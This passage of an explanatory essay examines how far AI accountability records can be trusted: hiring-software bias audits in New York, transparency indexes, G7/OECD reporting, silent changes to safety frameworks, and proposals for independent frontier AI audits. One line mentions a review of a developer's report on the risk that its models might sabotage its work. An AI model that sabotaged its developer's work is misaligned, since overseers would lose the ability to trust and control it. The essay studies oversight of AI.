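The published results looked better than auditors' accounts of the market would suggest. Auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

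Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing even a terrible result, but that result could then help somebody sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. The study can't prove that employers hid bad results, but its findings are what one would expect if they did.

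The city's own checks were weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City officials had not used their own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

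The comptroller also tested the complaints system, on which enforcement mainly depended, and found that three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The comptroller's review was also limited, because reading published audits more carefully can reveal missing or faulty information but not whether the software treated a particular applicant unfairly.

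### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers of general-purpose AI models tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

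The index measures openness rather than safety. One of its indicators is whether the developer has measured and disclosed the effect of the safeguards it adds in the later stages of training. A company could earn that point by publishing results that show its safeguards work badly, while a company with excellent safeguards would not earn the point if it kept its tests secret.

The average fell 17 points, from 58 the year before, but changes in how the index was compiled may account for some of the drop. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers compiled the information for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Companies that prepare their own reports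 tend to score higher. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

A company can also score low despite having published safety documents of a different kind. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them. Yet xAI had published a general safety framework by February 2025. The framework probably didn't count because the index scores information about a specific model, in this case Grok 3, and a general policy doesn't provide that.

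Other research relies on companies' descriptions of their own practices. In 2023 the G7 group of large economies began the Hiroshima AI Process, which later invited organisations to answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the scheme, and its paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses reports from 20 organisations. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes several layers of safeguards, including secure test environments, filters and fine-tuning. Some developers of highly capable models said they add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

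The OECD analysis shows what these organisations were willing to say in public. They volunteered and described their own practices, so the analysis can't show how common those practices are in the industry or whether anyone follows them. Participants also strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits its filter often fails could rank below one that never measured how often its filter fails.

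Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of these reports, including later submissions, along with 110 survey responses and interviews. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. For example, "we use human review for serious alerts" could describe an existing team or one the company hopes to hire.

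Part of the problem was that many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking for more detail and for information about any independent audits, including who did them and the results. The OECD has since revised the framework, and its next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

### Promises that change between versions

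Safety frameworks are easier to check than general descriptions because they contain specific commitments, but companies revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the available public versions of 12 AI developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu wanted to find out whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

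In eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of the changes. Zhu found 392 material changes in these pairs, such as a different threshold or a weaker obligation. For 252 of them, or 64 percent, the account didn't state what had changed and in which direction. It mentioned the commitment or its general subject in 134 of those cases and mentioned neither in the other 118.

Google DeepMind's announcement of one revision said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the revision removed a number from the description of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to count as dangerous. The earlier text gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one referred only to "historical rates".

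Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, although companies also added 173 new commitments. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to identify 70 percent of those that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

These percentages depend on how Zhu divided the texts into commitments and judged each change. AI models from Anthropic, one of the 12 developers, did much of the first classification, and no other person classified the changes independently. When two other Anthropic models reclassified a sample, they put the share of unidentified changes at 52 and 55 percent, compared with Zhu's 58 percent for the same sample. The main finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on small differences in judgement, but a check by other people would be more convincing.

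The study covers what companies promised, which may differ from what they did. A company might drop a promise to use outside testers but keep using them, or stop using them without withdrawing the promise. Zhu also can't say why a company left something out, since the person who wrote the summary may have focused on what was new.

The omissions could still matter in court. A lawyer investigating a decision from June 2025 needs the framework that applied that month, and a summary of later revisions may not reveal what it said. Zhu points out that a company can meet SB 53's duty to explain a changed framework without listing each change, and proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of every change. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work, and Anthropic already publishes one for some of its revisions.

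### What makes a record convincing

A record is more convincing if it was made at the time, before anyone knew the outcome. It also needs a date and a version number, although companies can get these wrong. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework with a different text under the same label or web address. One protection is a digital fingerprint, a string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If an outsider holds the fingerprint, the company can't replace the document unnoticed.

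A test result should also identify the exact model that people used. The transparency index, for example, scored OpenAI on its o3 model and Anthropic on Claude 4. Both companies have since released newer models, and the old scores may not describe their disclosures about those models.

The record should include failed tests, because leaving them out can make an accurate number misleading. Suppose a company's software catches 90 percent of dangerous conversations, and the company tests it ten times, each time on 100 different dangerous conversations. The results will vary by chance, and the best will typically be about 94 or 95 percent. If the company publishes only that result, it exaggerates how well the software works.

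Links to operating logs let a reader compare the test with real use. Someone who has access to the underlying evidence and nothing to gain from a good result should also check the record.

The invented chatbot company states on its website, "We get help to users in crisis." In its model report, it states that the detection software found 96 percent of the dangerous conversations in a test. According to its incident log, an alert arrived on 10 September and nobody opened it.

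| Question | Marketing statement | Model report | Incident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did somebody make it at the time? | Not tied to any event | Yes, if the company wrote it before release | Yes, if the software records each event as it happens |
| Does it have a date and version? | Often neither | Usually both | A date, but perhaps no software version |
| Does it identify the exact model? | No, only the product | Yes, unless the model changed after the test | Only if each entry includes the model version |
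| Does it include failures? | No | Only if the company reports every test | Yes, but only those that somebody noticed |
| Does it link to operating logs? | No | Rarely | Yes, if it identifies the original alert |
| Has an independent person checked it? | Rarely | Sometimes, for some of the tests | Rarely, before a dispute |

The marketing statement does badly on every question, but it is good evidence of what the company promised its customers. The incident log is the best evidence of what happened on 10 September, but it leaves out users whom the detection software missed.

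The model report is more useful alongside other records. Suppose the company receives complaints about 50 users who told the chatbot that they were in danger. If the software detected 96 percent of such users, the log should contain alerts for about 48 of them, but it contains only 30. The test conversations may have been easier than real ones, or families may be more likely to complain when the software misses someone. To find out which, an investigator would need a random sample of conversations, not just the ones that led to complaints.

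### What auditors would need to see

Several of these checks require confidential information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts get access to that information, check developers' claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how managers make safety decisions. They would also cover AI addiction and encouragement of self-harm by chatbots, so they would include the dangers alleged in the Raine case.

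According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to a model as ordinary users. Companies usually set the terms in confidential contracts and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The reports that companies published with their models often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Most assessments examined a system at a single point in time, even though developers often changed their systems afterwards.

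Access determines what an auditor can check. With an ordinary account, an auditor of the crisis chatbot could type in worrying messages and read the replies, but couldn't see whether the software raised an alert or how long a reviewer took to open it. With access to the company's records and staff, the auditor could choose a random sample of conversations, check which version of the model handled them, read the failed tests and talk to reviewers without their manager present.

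New York's hiring law shows what happens without this kind of access. Most employers get their hiring software from another company, and *Null Compliance* notes that the employer and its auditor typically can't examine the software's inner workings or training data. Even an honest, skilled auditor may have to rely on data that somebody else provides.

For the most detailed audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings, how it was trained, how the company divides computing power between projects, and the company's governance records. To protect trade secrets, only a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. AI tools could also summarise information that the company can't safely share.

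They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit covers:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for all frontier developers. One early example is a review by the research organisation METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.
- Level 2 would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
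- Levels 3 and 4 would require methods that didn't yet exist when they wrote. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when an important one no longer holds. If an auditor approved the crisis chatbot on 1 May and the company replaced the detection software on 10 May, the company could no longer cite the approval as evidence that detection works.

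Some companies have begun to give outsiders more access, as OpenAI has in its pilot with four assessors. Before relying on the results, a reader would need to know which records the assessors saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether they could publish criticism without the company's approval.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason not to upset a company that chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop huge accounting frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. The danger could be greater in frontier AI because there are so few developers that an audit firm might lose a quarter of its income if one of them left.

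Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and their plants polluted less.

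The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the random choice, the separate payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It is also easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to repeat a judgement about whether an AI model is safe. Still, the results suggest that calling an auditor independent isn't enough if the company can replace it with a friendlier one. New York's hiring law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but employers still hire their own auditors.

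Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, and requiring people who move between auditing and the AI industry to wait before starting the new job. They also suggest standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a central fund like the one in Gujarat, though someone would still have to decide how much each developer pays and who assigns the auditors.

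Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to ask for evidence that audits prevent harm, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong. There is little such evidence yet for frontier AI. If only the more careful developers pay for audits, their competitors also gain a cost advantage, and the riskiest systems may go unexamined.

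Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts to do the audits themselves or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other scandals to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Such a body would need the staff and expertise to examine audits more closely than New York City's agency did.
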